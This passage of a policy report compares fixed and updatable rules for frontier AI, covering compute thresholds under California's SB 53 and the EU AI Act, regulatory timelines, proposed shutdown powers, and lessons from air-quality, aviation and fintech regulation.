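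A legal nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on 14 October, seeking documents about safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas, so the investigation has moved beyond informal questions, but they don't mean the FTC believes either company broke the law.

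## Whether fixed limits or updatable rules have kept pace

The agent incidents of 2026 exposed two legal gaps that officials could not close on their own. California's list of critical safety incidents did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the EU's AI Act may not cover models still in testing. Because both limits are in statutes, California needs new legislation to change its list, and the EU needs either new legislation or a court ruling that interprets the Act more broadly. Advocates of adaptive regulation want legislators to expect such mistakes and give someone the duty and power to correct them.

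### How a law can plan for its own revision

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term "planned adaptation" only when a government commits in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. An agency that revises its rules without new facts may simply be giving in to pressure, while a failing rule may stay in place if the agency gathers facts but never acts on them. The US highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

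The researchers found 32 American initiatives meant to review existing rules, mostly on the environment, health and safety. Only five met both conditions: those for air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. A review clause is therefore weak evidence that a review will happen. In all five qualifying programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule, which makes it harder for officials to slant the science towards a decision they already prefer.

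A law can also stay current without amendment if it sets a goal and leaves the method open. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules are easier to follow, give companies more certainty, and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles under close official supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. This works only if the regulator has enough experts. Otherwise, each company ends up judging its own compliance.

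Frontier AI regimes use four main ways to adapt.

| Way to adapt | Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The legislature, after a report | SB 53's yearly review of its definitions | Nobody has to act on the report |
| Delegated power | An agency, within limits set by statute | The Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold | Few people outside the industry follow the decisions |
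| Codes and standards | Experts and industry, with official approval | The EU Code of Practice | Drafting can run late |
| Developer-written plans | The company | Safety frameworks under SB 53 | The company can loosen its own limits |

California twice considered letting state officials update the definitions in its AI bills, but adopted a scheduled review instead. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). According to the committee's September analysis, legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns. They instead told the Department of Technology to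 write a yearly report.

These reports cover only three definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer), so they need not examine the duties, the fines or the list of incidents. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature is free to ignore it. It is therefore generous to present the reports as the law's "responsiveness", as the Governor of California (2025) did, or to call the law "designed to evolve", as the law firm Orrick does in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

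### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules let companies plan. A developer may order chips and book data-centre space more than a year before it finishes training a model, so it needs to know which duties will apply when training ends. Frequent changes also make compliance riskier. Suppose one company spends $300 million on a secure facility to meet a new rule, while its rival waits, hoping officials will relax the rule. If they do, the company that obeyed has lost that money, and next time it will probably wait too. McCray and colleagues give this as a respectable reason for agencies to value stability, and speculate that many companies would rather have a poor rule that stays the same than one that keeps changing.

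A fixed numerical limit also applies equally to all companies. An official who can choose which models to regulate could spare a political ally or single out a critic, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. In June 2026 the US government used a flexible power to restrict two models from one developer without publishing its evidence, which shows why companies might want the limits written down in advance.

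The other main worry is lobbying, because every review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule. A large developer can send lawyers to every review, while a small charity may manage only one. Some developers welcome repeated revision. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues for agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules as capabilities evolve. OpenAI may well be sincere, but it would also have more influence over a long series of technical revisions than most of its critics would.

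Rules written into statute are still subject to lobbying. Before SB 53 passed, it lost its audits, the Attorney General's power to update it and a lower revenue threshold. A statute's advantage is that most of this bargaining happens once, before legislators vote on the result in public.

### The compute threshold as a worked example

Compute thresholds are the clearest fixed limits in these laws. A standard approximation for training compute is

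C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. For each parameter and token, the computer performs about two operations to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so N counts only the active ones.

Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

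6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations is nearly ten times the EU's threshold but 4 per cent below California's. If the developer then spends another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model under California law. Another 1.7 trillion tokens in the original training run would also have taken it over the threshold. A developer could therefore avoid the law by training on about 4 per cent less data, with almost no loss in the model's abilities. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports this worry about a "regulatory cliff". This would not work at the EU's threshold, because the Commission can designate an equally capable model that falls below it.

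The compute count under SB 53 is open to dispute because the law doesn't mention the compute a developer uses to generate training data for a new model with an older one. That compute can be substantial.

### Why sources disagree about who is covered

Brookings says that no current model meets the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. It also says that the law covers about five to eight companies. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a company can't be a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue, unless it is already a frontier developer. The first statement also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates, in which three models had passed the threshold by May 2026. But SB 53 applies once a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can cover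 more companies than have finished such a model.

A second dispute concerns companies that adapt other developers' models. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Lawfare points out that Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service if the law adds the original developer's compute to Airbnb's own. If the law counts only the compute a company uses itself, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build on open models near the frontier with little oversight.

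The official definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, describes a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. That seems to settle Airbnb's case, since a company that only fine-tunes Qwen would probably fall outside the definition. The gap remains for companies like Cursor. A proposal in Lawfare would have the department count cumulative compute while narrowing which companies qualify, but the department can only recommend such a change.

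Secrecy makes both disputes harder to resolve. An outsider might know that a developer used 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, but only be able to estimate that training lasted 60 to 100 days and that the chips ran at 30 to 50 per cent of their maximum speed. The total could then be anything from 3.9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the outsider can't tell whether SB 53 applies. Requiring developers to report compute to the state in confidence would fix this more easily than a better definition.

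### Efficiency gains and growing budgets

Even if compute is measured perfectly, a fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to danger over time, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At that rate, a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today would need only 10^26, California's threshold, in eight months and 10^25, the EU's threshold, in about three years. An equally dangerous model could then escape both thresholds.

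Orrick expects more models to cross the fixed threshold as computing power gets cheaper and companies spend more on it, including some from developers well behind the leaders. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models while missing a few unusually efficient ones.

Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem and worsen the second. California's review leans towards raising it, because the department must recommend definitions that keep the law focused on the frontier, which moves up as training runs grow. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after larger models appear. The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in future and might need additional legislation.

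The 2025 California report suggested that regulators consider evaluations of a model's risks and its "downstream footprint" as well as its size, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). These are better measures of danger than size, but a developer can't know them before training begins. The EU combines a compute threshold with a power to designate smaller models, which is a sensible compromise because most companies can predict their status and officials can still deal with exceptions.

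### How long the rules took

The table gives the months since work on each set of rules began.

| Regime | Start | Adopted | Duties apply | First public enforcement step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021: Commission's proposal | August 2024: in force (39 months) | August 2025 for general-purpose models (51 months) | August 2026: requests for information (64 months) |
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024: drafting begins | July 2025: published (9 months) | August 2025, through the Act (10 months) | August 2026, through the Act (23 months) |
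| California SB 53 | January 2025: bill introduced | September 2025: signed (under 9 months) | January 2026 (12 months) | None by early December 2026 (23 months) |

The figure of 64 months overstates how slow the EU was on frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators settled on those rules, including the 10^25 threshold, in December 2023. The duties began to apply 20 months after that agreement, and the Commission made its first formal requests about 32 months after it. California's Legislature passed SB 53 about as fast as the EU's experts wrote the Code, so passing a statute doesn't always take longer than writing a code.

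Models changed a great deal over the same period. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do software tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

| Date | Stage of regulation | A leading model of the time | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the Act | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Early 2025 | California debates SB 53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
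| August 2025 | EU duties on models apply | GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine providers | Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, so the last figure is only a lower bound. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, developers have since released more models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

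The time horizon of frontier models grew about 60-fold between the EU's political agreement on the AI Act and the date the Act's duties applied. The Act did not become outdated to the same degree, because its duty to use state-of-the-art evaluation methods also covers new kinds of system. The parts that became outdated were those that assumed a particular path to harm, especially that models become dangerous only after release. A law that is slow to take effect can therefore cope with fast-changing technology if its drafters avoid such assumptions, though they can't always recognise them at the time.

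Codes also become outdated. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, a code reviewed every two years must last through six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. The chairs proposed emergency updates for very rare cases, but these may need to become more routine.

Avoiding legislation hasn't kept governments up to date either. Britain has no statute on frontier models, so its government can adjust its approach at any time. Yet in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the most capable models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". The gaps it lists include a lack of legal powers to gain access to models, and officials need legal powers to make companies follow a policy, however easily they can change it.

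### Updates that tightened and loosened the rules

California's proposed update would make its rules much stricter. In September 2026, after the agent incidents, Governor Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Their report, which he released on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

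CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists more specific proposals. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to report more kinds of incident. The state would license auditors, and might assign them to companies so that developers no longer choose their own. Whistleblower protection would also extend to contractors and former employees.

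Two of the recommended powers go well beyond SB 53. Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, that developers could challenge it in court, and that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance, which fits the definition of planned adaptation well.

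The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, it would do so by capping the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. This cap would face the same measurement problems as the training threshold. For example, officials would have to decide whether to count an engineer's use of an AI model to fix a bug in the company's training code, which is arguably AI doing AI research.

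None of these recommendations is law. In CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), the governor says that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the report and that he will order agencies to start preparing for them. The new Legislature convenes on 7 December, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to build on the report. A crisis prompted the recommendations, not SB 53's scheduled review, whose first report is not yet due. McCray and colleagues developed planned adaptation as an alternative to crisis-driven change.

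The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, mostly loosened the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

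A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. The EU had left the details to a process that was supposed to be flexible, and when that process ran late, legislators had to postpone the duties. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines and only eight months after the Commission proposed them. This shows that European legislators can act fast under a deadline. But companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by it, which is the problem supporters of fixed rules warn about.

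New York loosened its RAISE Act before it ever applied. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. Amendments in March 2026 cut these by 90 per cent. Models became considerably more capable in those nine months, so industry opposition and negotiations with the governor are more plausible explanations than new evidence of lower risk.

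### Evidence from other industries

American air-quality standards are the best-developed example of planned adaptation that McCray and colleagues found. Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, outside specialists check the summary, and other officials then recommend whether to change the standard. The EPA often missed this deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

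The standard for particulate matter improved the most. Regulators first measured all suspended particles, then only those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews. Reducing particulate matter accounts for roughly two-thirds of the estimated benefits of all American regulation, according to figures McCray and colleagues cite, so it mattered which particles regulators measured. AI regulators face a similar problem with training compute, which may prove as crude a measure as total suspended particles.

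Aviation offers a faster model, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident without waiting for a scheduled review. The board also studies near misses. It cannot change the rules itself, but it has made well over 10,000 recommendations and authorities have adopted more than 80 per cent of them. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the government of resisting the board's advice. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators needed OpenAI's permission to see its records and agreed not to examine its safeguards. An independent board with a legal right of access could have examined both the records and the safeguards.

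These cases show that planned adaptation is feasible, but not how much safer it makes people. McCray and colleagues searched informally, covered only the United States, and did not compare the five programmes with similar ones whose rules stayed fixed. The reviews may also have worked because air pollution changes slowly enough for a five-year interval, which is reasonable for studying lung disease but far too long for frontier AI.

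Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested a more flexible approach in 2016, when it opened a regulatory sandbox in which selected firms try new products on real customers under supervision. Brookings compares SB 53 to this kind of co-regulation. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2024) that after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

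Because firms entered in groups at different times, the researchers could compare early entrants with later ones, a stronger test than a simple before-and-after comparison. But the regulator chose promising firms, so some of the benefit may have come from its implied approval. The study measured funding and business success, not harm to customers. It is good evidence that flexible supervision can help small companies, but frontier developers already raise billions, and a failed test of a payments app is much easier to contain than an escaped AI agent.

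### What to fix and what to leave open

The parts of a regime that don't depend on current technology are better fixed. They include the basic duty to control severe risks, officials' power to inspect models and records, protection for whistleblowers, and the maximum fines. These won't become obsolete when a new kind of model appears, and companies have strong reasons to weaken them. Compute thresholds, test methods, security requirements, and the list of reportable incidents are better left open to revision because each depends on facts that may change within a year.

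A legislature could let an agency revise these details without giving it unlimited discretion. It could allow the agency to move the compute threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 with published reasons and six months' notice. It could also let the agency add new kinds of reportable incident but keep for itself the power to remove them. California could then have added loss of control during testing to its list in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for a new Legislature. The agency might add too much, but having to file an unnecessary report burdens a developer far less than a needless ban would.

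The evidence for this division is modest, consisting of a few well-documented cases from other industries, gaps in two frontier laws, and reasoning about incentives. No study has compared similar frontier developers under fixed and updatable rules. The EU has had the power to adjust its compute threshold by delegated act, but the threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026, so the main advantage of the updatable design remains largely untested. A small test will come in 2027, when California's Legislature receives the first report on SB 53's definitions and decides whether to act on it.
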